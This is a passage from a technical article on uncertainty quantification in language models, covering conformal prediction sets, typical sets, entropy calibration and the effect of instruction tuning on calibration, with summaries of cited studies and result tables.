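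For a large vocabulary, guaranteed coverage may require very large regions. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2B, a base model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, on questions about a supplied passage. The true outcome was the first token of the correct answer. To cover 90% of these tokens, they needed a threshold of 0.985, and the average region contained 847 tokens. They reduced this average to 4.3 by removing rarely used tokens and lowering the temperature to 0.1. However, lowering the temperature alone gave only 76% coverage. Under the theorem, this is practically impossible if they recalculated the threshold on comparable cases, so their results are hard to rely on.

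Conformal prediction gives the chosen coverage whether the model is good or bad, so reaching 90% doesn't measure how well calibrated the model was. The size of the regions is more informative. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared nine open models or model series on five language tasks and found that answers with smaller regions were generally more accurate. But the model's top answer was sometimes right even when the region included every option.

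### When the cases are not exchangeable

A threshold based on history questions carries no guarantee for chemistry questions. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) states that the guarantee requires held-out and new questions to come from the same distribution. Successive tokens in a text are a further problem because each token depends on those before it and their order matters.

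Ravfogel and colleagues give two reasons to think that this dependence does little harm. First, other researchers had shown that conformal prediction loses little coverage when distant parts of a sequence are nearly independent, although the size of the loss is difficult to calculate. Second, Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with one random token from each sentence, which made the cases almost independent. Neither reason applies when the new text comes from a different source.

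Ulmer and colleagues instead choose a new threshold for every token. They first store the network's internal state and the score of the true token for many positions in held-out texts. Before the model predicts a new token, the program finds the 100 stored positions with the most similar internal states and gives each a weight that decreases with distance. It then adds up these weights, starting with the position that has the lowest score, and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes an extra weight of 1 for the new token.

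The theorem for weighted cases, which they take from earlier work by Barber and colleagues, gives a weaker guarantee:

P(region contains the true outcome) ≥ level − sum over held-out cases of (normalised weight × distance between distributions)

The distance is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced the held-out case and the one that produced the new case. If cases that carry a tenth of the weight come from a distribution at distance 0.5, the guarantee falls from 90% to 85%. Nobody can compute the loss in practice because the distributions are unknown. The original proof also assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, but here they do. The guarantee is therefore mainly a reason to try the method, and tests are needed to measure how well it performs.

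Ulmer and colleagues took their held-out cases from Wikipedia and tested the two OPT models on web pages:

| Method, aiming for 90% | Coverage | Average share of the vocabulary in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-p | 89–90% | 5% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues' thresholds by entropy | 99% | 88–90% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94–97% | 15–59% |

Setting thresholds by entropy produced almost useless regions. The nearest-neighbour method did better but still covered more than necessary. Its regions were at least three times as large as those of ordinary top-p, which had missed the target by only about a point. Even 5% of OPT's vocabulary is roughly 2,500 tokens, whereas the top-p sets at 0.9 in Garcés Arias and colleagues' tests contained 86 tokens on average. The reason for this difference is unclear.

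Nearest neighbours had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random noise to the models' internal representations to imitate unfamiliar input. Ordinary top-p regions stayed about the same size and their coverage on web text fell, while the nearest-neighbour regions grew and kept their coverage close to the target. In translation from German and Japanese into English, however, the nearest-neighbour method's coverage was only 83% to 91%. Neither conformal method made much difference to automatic scores of the generated text's quality.

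### Average coverage and individual cases

Regions can have the right coverage on average and still be unreliable for many users. Suppose a model's 90% regions contain the true answer 99% of the time on easy questions and 81% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are easy, the average is 90%. But for someone who asks only hard questions, the regions miss the true answer 19% of the time, nearly twice the stated 10%. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only average coverage.

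The choice of score affects how coverage is distributed. A fixed minimum probability for each token is one alternative to a fixed level. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of human tokens and kept an average of 91 tokens in the set, while top-p at 0.95 excluded 4.7% and kept an average of 211. The fixed minimum is more efficient on average, but it can exclude a great deal in contexts where many words are each very unlikely. Ulmer and colleagues similarly avoid scores based only on the true token's probability because these are known to give too much coverage in easy cases and too little in hard ones.

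To find such differences, researchers can measure coverage separately for groups of predictions. Ulmer and colleagues sorted predictions into 75 bins by the size of the region. For the larger OPT model, ordinary top-p covered 89.5% of the true tokens overall, but none in its worst bin. Interpreting that worst-case figure requires knowing how many predictions the bin contains. It can contain no more than about 2% of them, because the average shortfall across bins, weighted by the number of predictions, was only about one point.

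The groups must also depend only on what is known before the outcome. Garcés Arias and colleagues report that in three GPT-2 models, the ten most probable tokens excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". A perfectly calibrated model could show the same difference, because nouns are harder to predict and the kind of word is part of the outcome. For the same reason, Ravfogel and colleagues' observation that OPT is overconfident when the true token is a function word doesn't by itself show miscalibration. Their entropy-based groups don't have this problem.

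Ideally, a region would have the right coverage in each individual context. Kazantsev and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. They explain that correct coverage at every region size would reveal a context's whole true distribution, which a single observed outcome can't do. For example, if the region {A} had exactly 60% coverage in one context and {A, B} had exactly 90%, B's true probability there would be 30%.

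A method can have the right coverage in every context and still be useless. For example, a program that returned the whole vocabulary at random nine times out of ten, and an empty region otherwise, would have exactly 90% coverage in every context, but its regions would be useless. Tests of coverage therefore need to report the size of the regions too. They also need groups large enough to measure coverage precisely. With 100 independent cases in a group, the measured coverage of a correct 90% region has a standard error of three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it is about one point.

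## The region for whole answers and long texts

A program can list every possible next token, but not every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. The region can still be defined in principle by sorting all texts by probability and taking them from the top until their probabilities add up to 90%. But the most probable text may be unlike anything the model normally generates.

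### The likeliest text and typical texts

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. But its probability is 0.6 to the power of 100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody would ever see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%.

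Information theorists describe the sequences that do turn up as the typical set. A sequence of n tosses belongs to it if its average log loss is close to the coin's entropy H, the average log loss to expect per toss:

| −(1/n) × ln p(sequence) − H | ≤ tolerance

For this coin, H is 0.673. The all-heads sequence has a loss of only 0.511 per toss, which is too low to be typical. With a tolerance of 0.041, the typical set contains every sequence with 50 to 70 heads. For any tolerance, the total probability of the typical set approaches 100% as the number of tosses grows.

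The typical set and the 90% region overlap, but they are not the same:

| Number of heads | Total probability | In the 90% region | In the typical set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 to 100 | 1.5% | yes | no |
| 55 to 70 | 85.4% | yes | yes |
| 54 | 3.8% | most of them | yes |
| 50 to 53 | 7.6% | no | yes |
| 0 to 49 | 1.7% | no | no |

The region includes the all-heads sequence, its most probable member, but the typical set does not. This makes little difference to coverage, because about 98% of the region's probability belongs to typical sequences. However, the all-heads sequence is not representative of the rest of the region.

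Similar results hold for text. According to *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), the fraction of all grammatical texts that are more probable than typical ones shrinks toward zero as length increases. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to avoid the most probable text. A text with the most probable word at every step is entirely predictable, so it carries almost no information.

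The theory of typical sets fits language models imperfectly. It assumes that a text's statistics stay the same throughout, and that a single long text would eventually reveal all of them. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that language models break the second assumption, since a text that has reached its end marker never starts again.

A program can check whether a text is in the region without listing all texts. The text's score is the total probability of all more probable texts, which is also the chance that a text sampled from the model would be more probable. The program can estimate this score for a human-written continuation of a prompt by sampling 100 continuations from the model, cutting them to the same length, and counting how many are more probable. If fewer than 90 are, the human text is inside the 90% region, give or take sampling error. If the model matched human writing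 perfectly, the human text would be equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks.

### Searching for the likeliest translation

Machine translation provides the best-known evidence that the most probable text can be bad. Translation programs usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program drops any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far.

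When a model translated 2,169 English news sentences into German, its most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker, for 51.8% of them. This happened for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with ten partial translations failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, but these errors improved the results. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. Requiring a translation at least a quarter as long as the original helped only slightly, because exact search then often found translations that were barely long enough.

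An empty text can be more probable than the best real translation. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001% at the start, and the best real translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 50% each. That translation then has a probability of about 0.0001%, a tenth that of the empty text. Yet if the program sampled translations instead of searching for the likeliest, only one in 100,000 would be empty.

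Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought did not account for whether a translation conveys the original's content. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the most probable text. They found that the models' distributions reproduce various statistics of human translations well, while beam search results deviate from those statistics. They argue that the most likely translations have so little probability that the choice among them is "essentially arbitrary". They recommend rules that use the whole distribution, such as choosing the translation that is most similar on average to the others the model might produce.

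A well-calibrated model can still rate an empty translation as the most likely one. If one in 100,000 translations in the training data were blank by mistake, a model that matched the data perfectly would give the blank a probability of 0.001%, which would still be higher than the probability of any good translation of a long sentence. But Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most likely translation was empty much less often, 25.8% of the time, in a larger and highly optimised model, so the rate partly depends on the model. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) supports Eikema and Aziz's view that critics should judge the whole distribution, but it also examines why the most likely texts can be bad and how searches for them can still be useful. All these results come from specialised translation models of 2019 and 2020, and the rates may be very different in current language models.

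### Regions made of meanings

For short answers, a region can consist of semantic classes instead of exact strings. A program samples many answers, groups them into classes by meaning, and adds the classes to the region, largest first, until they contain at least 90% of the samples. In the Darwin example, the wordings that name Darwin have a total probability of 0.85. If Alfred Russel Wallace has 0.08 and other names share 0.07, the 90% region is Darwin and Wallace. A region of strings would begin with "Charles Darwin" and "Darwin", which together have 0.69, and then add many rarer wordings of the same answer.

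The program can include only meanings it has sampled. An answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 50 samples 36% of the time. The Good-Turing method, which was used in the argument about hallucination to estimate the share of unseen facts, also works here. The share of samples whose meaning occurs only once estimates the total probability of all the meanings that never came up. If 10 of the 50 samples have a meaning that occurs only once, about 20% of the probability is on unseen answers. The sampled meanings then hold only about 80%, so no region made from them can reach 90%.

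Coverage also needs its own test, because Nakkiran and colleagues' results concern only the most common meaning. Conformal prediction can correct the size of these regions using held-out questions. But if the right answer is missing from every sample on 15% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage above 85% unless the region may also include "any other answer".

Many requests have several acceptable answers with different meanings. For example, two good summaries of a news article may select different facts. In such cases it makes more sense to ask whether a set contains at least one acceptable answer than whether it contains the one true outcome.

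### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build such a set as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if it is too similar to one already in the set, or if its estimated quality is too low. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or if the number of samples has reached a limit. Otherwise return to the first step.

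Each of the three tests (similarity, quality and confidence) has a threshold. To set them, the researchers use held-out prompts and a rule that decides whether an answer is acceptable. The guarantee contains two probabilities:

P( P(set contains an acceptable answer | held-out cases) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance of drawing held-out cases that give thresholds with at least 90% coverage on new prompts. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees the target coverage only on average over draws of the held-out cases.

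This stricter guarantee requires a margin of safety. Suppose there are 200 held-out prompts and only one combination of thresholds to check. A procedure with a true failure rate of 10% would fail on about 20 of them, but by luck it would fail on 12 or fewer about 3% of the time and on 13 or fewer about 6% of the time. So the thresholds pass if there are at most 12 failures. The full method also adjusts for the number of combinations it tries, then picks a passing one that produces small sets with few wasted samples.

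The number of samples needed depends on how often the model gives an acceptable answer. If each sample had an independent 30% chance, seven would be enough for 90% coverage. If the chance were 5%, even 20 samples would include an acceptable answer only 64% of the time. When no thresholds can meet the target, the method abstains.

Quach and colleagues tested it on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with a limit of 20 samples. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave sets less than half as large as taking a fixed number of samples. But the guarantee's value depends on the rule for what counts as acceptable. A summary was acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with one written by a person, so an acceptable summary could still contain a false statement. An X-ray report was acceptable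 if an automated labeller found the same conditions in it as in a radiologist's report.

As with other conformal sets, the 90% comes from the held-out cases, not from the model's own probabilities. The user also has to work out which answer in the set is acceptable.

### Cutting an answer back until it holds

The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single answer instead. It treats the answer as representing a region made up of all the statements that imply it. The region for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the more specific statement that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The answer is correct exactly when its region contains the truth. Removing a detail makes the answer vaguer and its region larger, and an answer with every detail removed can't be wrong because it makes no claims.

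In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. The main way to score a claim was to sample five more answers and count how many contained it. Suppose an answer has four claims with counts of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the third is false. Deleting every claim with a count of 2 or less makes the answer correct, but it also removes the fourth claim, which is true. For each held-out answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold for which the remaining claims are all true, both at that threshold and at any higher one. They then sort these thresholds and choose one for new answers as in ordinary conformal prediction, with the same guarantee.

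They tested 50 prompts of each of three kinds and checked the claims themselves, using Google. Before any cuts, about 25–30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Raising this to 80% meant deleting about half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 points, from above 75%. On mathematical problems, deleting a tenth produced a similar gain.

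Average accuracy closely matched the targets over 1,000 random splits of the prompts into held-out and test halves. In a single split, with 25 prompts in each half, accuracy typically differed from that average by about nine points. Reliability may also vary with the subject of the answer, according to Bay Area Science's announcement of a talk on later methods, *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models*.

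Another limit is that the method checks each claim separately. It counts an answer as factual if the reference information supports every remaining claim, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains. In a mathematical solution, the method could keep a true step but delete the steps that justify it.

Empty answers complicate the guarantee further, because they count as correct. If 80% of a system's answers were correct but 30% were empty, only 71% of the non-empty answers would be correct. In the biography test, most answers kept about half their claims, so empty answers were not the main reason for the improvement. But a user who reads only the non-empty answers would want a guarantee about those alone.

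*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) aims to guarantee that at least a chosen share of the responses its method accepts are correct. Its proof multiplies scores for the parts of a response and treats the product as the true probability that the whole response is correct. If every accepted response has at least a 90% true probability of being correct, at least 90% of them are correct on average. This argument requires calibrated scores, whereas the guarantees of Quach and colleagues and of Mohri and Hashimoto hold no matter how poor the scores are.

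### Entropy calibration

Text sampled from a model at temperature 1 nearly always belongs to the model's typical set, even when people find it incoherent. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a paradox, because there then seems to be no reason to steer a model towards typical text. The paradox disappears if texts typical of the model differ from texts typical of people.

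Entropy calibration tests for one such difference by comparing two averages over the same prompts and lengths:

entropy = average of −ln p(text) over texts sampled from the model

log loss = average of −ln p(text) over texts written by people

A model is entropy-calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss. The earlier model gave probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to answers A, B and C, which were correct with frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). It passed the top-answer test but fails this one, because its entropy is 0.90 and its log loss is 1.12. Its log loss is higher than its own probabilities imply, which is a form of overconfidence.

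The comparison is also some evidence about coverage. If a model's entropy is much too high, human texts will usually be more probable than the texts it samples, so they will fall inside its 90% region more than 90% of the time. If its entropy is too low, too many human texts will fall outside. However, matching averages don't guarantee correct coverage, because errors on different prompts can cancel out. A model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency in the language would be entropy-calibrated but generate nonsense.

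Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced this test in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* and found that the models of the time failed it. They reported the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on long texts it generated. Three other models also had higher perplexity on their own text than on real text, and entropy rose as the generated texts got longer.

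They also proved that a model with a very small error per token can still drift far from human text. For example, a model could imitate people perfectly, except that at each token it has a one in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. On human text, this flaw raises the average loss by only about 0.001 per token. But in texts of 1,000 tokens that the model generates itself, about 37% of the tokens will be random. A low log loss on human text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's own long texts will resemble human ones.

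### Does the drift shrink in larger models?

Cao and colleagues ran the same comparison on four much newer families of base models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text and stopping after at most 1,024 tokens. The log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly at later tokens, so the growing gap between entropy and log loss came mainly from rising entropy.

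The calibration error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to some power. An exponent of zero means that size makes no difference, and a negative one means that larger models have smaller errors. The measured exponents are approximate:

| Kind of text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Prediction from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
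| Stories | 0 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.33 |

A model ten times larger has about a quarter less error if the exponent is −0.13, and less than half as much error if it is −0.35.

The predictions in the last column come from a simple model of how a text goes wrong. A program counts how often each token occurs in m training tokens, then generates text from these counts. If it produces a token that occurred only once, it "derails", and everything after that has high entropy. The chance of derailing at each step is the share of the training data made up of tokens that occur once. The same kind of quantity sets the minimum rate of false statements in Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

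How fast this share falls depends on how common rare tokens are. If the frequency of the token ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the share shrinks in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

When α is 1, the exponent is zero, and more data doesn't help because new rare tokens keep appearing. When α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3. Cao and colleagues measured an α of about 0.9 for Wikipedia, 1.1 for stories and 1.5 for code, which has fewer rare tokens. The predictions assume that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

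The predicted order is broadly right, but the evidence comes from only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more. They suspect that the newer families improve faster with size because their developers added a stage of training on better and less varied text. Outsiders can't check this because the developers of three of the four families have not published their training details.

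### The cost of reducing entropy

People reduce the drift by restricting generation with top-p sampling or a lower temperature. This makes the text more coherent but less varied. It also makes the model a worse predictor of human writing. A model restricted to the top-p set at 0.9 assigns zero probability to the roughly 9% of human tokens that Garcés Arias and colleagues found outside that set, so its log loss on human text is infinite.

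Cao and colleagues tested temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 and found that lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss. Entropy and log loss became equal at a similar temperature for models of all sizes, as one would expect if larger models drift about as much as smaller ones.

Instruction tuning had the same two effects, which may help explain how assistants can write long, coherent replies when their base models drift. In the largest tuned models, entropy fell below log loss, so they had too little entropy instead of too much. By the reasoning above, their 90% regions would probably contain human continuations less than 90% of the time. In the Llama 3 family, however, tuning appeared to increase the error, though the researchers suspect a problem with how their software split the text into tokens.

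### A correction without the cost

Braverman and colleagues had already proved that a temperature applied to whole texts would avoid this cost, but nobody can compute it. Cao and colleagues replace it with a correction to one token at a time:

new p(token) is proportional to p(token)^(1 + a) × exp(−a × future entropy)

Here a is an adjustable number, and future entropy is the total entropy of the text that would follow if the model chose this token. This correction mainly suppresses tokens with high future entropy, whereas lowering the temperature makes every improbable token rarer.

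Suppose the model gives a common token 98% and a rare one 2%, and *a* is 0.05. Without the second factor, the formula is ordinary temperature scaling at about 0.95, which lowers the rare token's probability to 1.7%. If the rare token would raise the future entropy from 100 to 120, the full correction lowers that probability to 0.6%. If both tokens lead to the same future entropy, the rare token's probability stays at 1.7%.

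The procedure works backwards from the last token of a text. At each position, it picks the value of a that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Setting a to zero would leave the model unchanged, so the best value can't increase the log loss. The slope of the loss is zero at that value, and the proof shows that this makes entropy match log loss. Similarly, a model is calibrated when no simple correction would lower its loss.

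The proof assumes that developers can train other models to predict future entropy accurately on new text. If these predictions are off by δ on average, the remaining calibration error is at most about 2δ per token, plus a small amount for imperfect choices of *a*. Cao and colleagues describe the procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token. For texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 131,072, that would be about 134 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated sampling.

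A rougher estimate of future entropy weakens the guarantee but can still help. Braverman and colleagues tried a version that estimates entropy only one token ahead. On an older type of neural network, it reduced the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

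## What instruction tuning does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated to correct answers, but few people use them. Assistants are built on instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning usually leaves a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Kadavath and colleagues noticed this in 2022, and two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, before and after instruction tuning. It sorted the probabilities each version gave to A, B, C and D across all the questions into bins, then plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's probabilities generally matched these frequencies, while the tuned model's matched them much less well. Lost knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since the two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice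 questions from a range of exams.

The plots test the probabilities of all four options, not just the top answer. If the four probabilities add up to 100%, they average 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. Overconfidence therefore has to appear at both ends of the plot, with high-probability options correct less often than predicted and low-probability options correct more often. The plots cover only one model and one kind of question, though, and OpenAI disclosed too little about the training for anyone to tell which stage made calibration worse.

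### Six pairs of open models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar comparison on six pairs of open models. Instruction tuning changes a model's parameters and also introduces a chat format, in which special markers show whether the user or the assistant wrote each part of the text. To separate these two changes, the paper tests each tuned model on MMLU twice, once in the plain format used for the base model and once in the chat format.

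| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
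| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average, while ECE rose by 15.8. The new parameters account for 13.1 of those points and the chat format for the other 2.7. The average Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.23, so the extra accuracy didn't make up for the lost calibration. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model. The families also differed widely. Tuning added 5 points to the ECE of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 36 to that of the small Gemma model.

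The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, as in OpenAI's plots, but the largest ones make sense only if they were calculated on the top answer alone. A model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.42 on its top answers and 0.21 averaged over all four options. The tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 58% of the time and has a reported Brier score of 0.42, so it must have given nearly 100% to a single letter on almost every question.

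### More confidence in its own answers

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability of the token "true". The tuned models were again worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.29 in the chat format, compared with 0.10 for the base models.

The researchers then placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's earlier reply. When the answer appeared as the assistant's own, the average probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher and the ECE was 9.8 points higher. Confidence increased more when the model had to write a percentage (18 points) or choose a phrase ranging from "very low" to "very high" (27 points).

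The experiment put each of the four options into the assistant's reply in turn. At most one option can be right, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to no more than 100%. It added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method, when the answers came from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Some extra confidence might be reasonable for an answer the model chose, because if a model is right 70% of the time, its choice is evidence for that answer. But the options here included ones the model would never have picked.

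The effect also appeared without listed options. The ECE from the "true" token was higher for answers framed as the model's own, by 14 points on school mathematics, 7 on TruthfulQA and 6 on MMLU. For GPT-5.2, a closed model, the difference on MMLU was 8 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking how likely it is to be correct. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and most of the damage to calibration shown in the table above remains.

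### How far the region narrows

ECE doesn't show how many continuations a model still treats as plausible, which determines the size of the high-probability region. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate this with the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(entropy of the whole output / number of tokens)

The term "branching factor" comes from picturing generation as a tree in which each token is a choice of branch. A tree with B branches at every step has B^N endings after N steps. The branching factor is the B for which such a tree, with all branches equally likely, would have the same entropy as the model. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always gave a single token 100% probability would have a branching factor of 1. For long texts, B^N is roughly the number of texts in the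 typical set, so a small difference in B makes a large difference in the size of that set.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and prompts made of random characters. Base models generally had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. The difference was greatest at the start of the output, where tuning in some cases reduced the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that is equivalent to going from about 249,000 equally likely openings to two or three.

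In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually fell as the text got longer. To see whether tuning caused this decline, the researchers replaced the start of the text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. The decline therefore comes mostly from the model conditioning on its own words, while tuning lowers the overall level. When the researchers compared tuning, model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt, tuning had by far the largest effect.

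How much tuning lowers the branching factor depends on the settings. On science questions from MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after. A low temperature already narrows the base model's distribution, so tuning can narrow it only slightly more.

The branching factor depends only on the model's own distribution, not on true outcomes, so a low value can't show that anything has gone wrong. A narrower region is a fault only if it contains the true outcome less often than its level. Much of the narrowing may be in wording. Asked for the capital of France, a base model might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital", while a tuned model might nearly always begin the same way. The branching factor would fall, but a region made of meanings would contain the same answer as before.

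A model can concentrate its probability on one answer and still be well calibrated. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a model's top answer from 60% to 95% on a set of questions. Its 90% region then shrinks to that single answer. If accuracy also rises to 95%, the region contains the correct answer 95% of the time, which is enough coverage, but if accuracy stays at 60%, it does so only 60% of the time.

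The small Gemma model is close to the second case. It gave nearly 100% probability to one letter on almost every question, so its 90% region would usually contain only that letter and would cover the correct answer about 58% of the time. This figure is an estimate from the model's accuracy and calibration scores, since coverage wasn't measured. Cao and colleagues found low entropy in the largest tuned models, and whether that is a defect depends on what counts as the true outcome. It is a defect in a model meant to predict human writing, but an assistant that answers questions correctly doesn't need the variety of human phrasing.

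### Which stage of training does the harm?

Two studies reached different conclusions about which stage of tuning harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed the harm to supervised fine-tuning and found that RLHF added no significant harm. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B, the supervised version was calibrated about as well as the base model, while the DPO version was much worse.

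Zhu and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B and measured ECE on three tasks: predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. For supervised fine-tuning, they used Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks, and 11,000 examples from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They cut the two datasets to the same size when comparing them.

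Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. In almost every experiment, calibration got worse as the model made more passes through the data, up to a maximum of three. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration then deteriorated quickly. A method called LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones, did much less harm with either dataset. The researchers also applied RLHF to the model that had made three passes through Alpaca, and its ECE did not rise significantly, even after three rounds.

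Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement about supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca is too uniform, and found that its responses cluster more tightly by meaning than OpenAssistant's. Calibration also gets worse with each pass over the data, which suggests overfitting. Błasiok and colleagues explain the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers the same way. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows for overfitting as an exception, so it is compatible with both results.

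The finding about RLHF is weaker because the experiment left little room for RLHF to harm calibration. The researchers used LoRA, which their own results show does little harm, and started from a model whose calibration Alpaca had already damaged. They also used an algorithm other than DPO. He et al., however, tested another project's versions of the same LLaMA-7B model and found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised its confidence on MMLU, whether or not accuracy improved.

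He and colleagues also compared tuned and base Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks. Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. In the larger models, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained. Including five solved examples in the prompt greatly improved the base models' calibration but had little effect on that of the tuned models.

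The choice of measure could explain another part of the dispute. On ordinary text and names, Zhu and colleagues counted only the exact next token as correct, so a tuned model that strongly prefers one phrasing would look overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues group phrasings by meaning, which removes this problem. But MMLU answers are single letters with no alternative phrasing, and supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration there too.

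The measured effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the measure, even in closely related models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed another Mistral-7B model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The entropy of its first token fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 0.70 after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning clearly narrowed this model's choice of first token, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that their model lost little calibration across meanings at the same stage.

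Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open series of models based on Llama 3.1 (8B), through three stages of tuning. They asked 22,267 factual questions and called an answer near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
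|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
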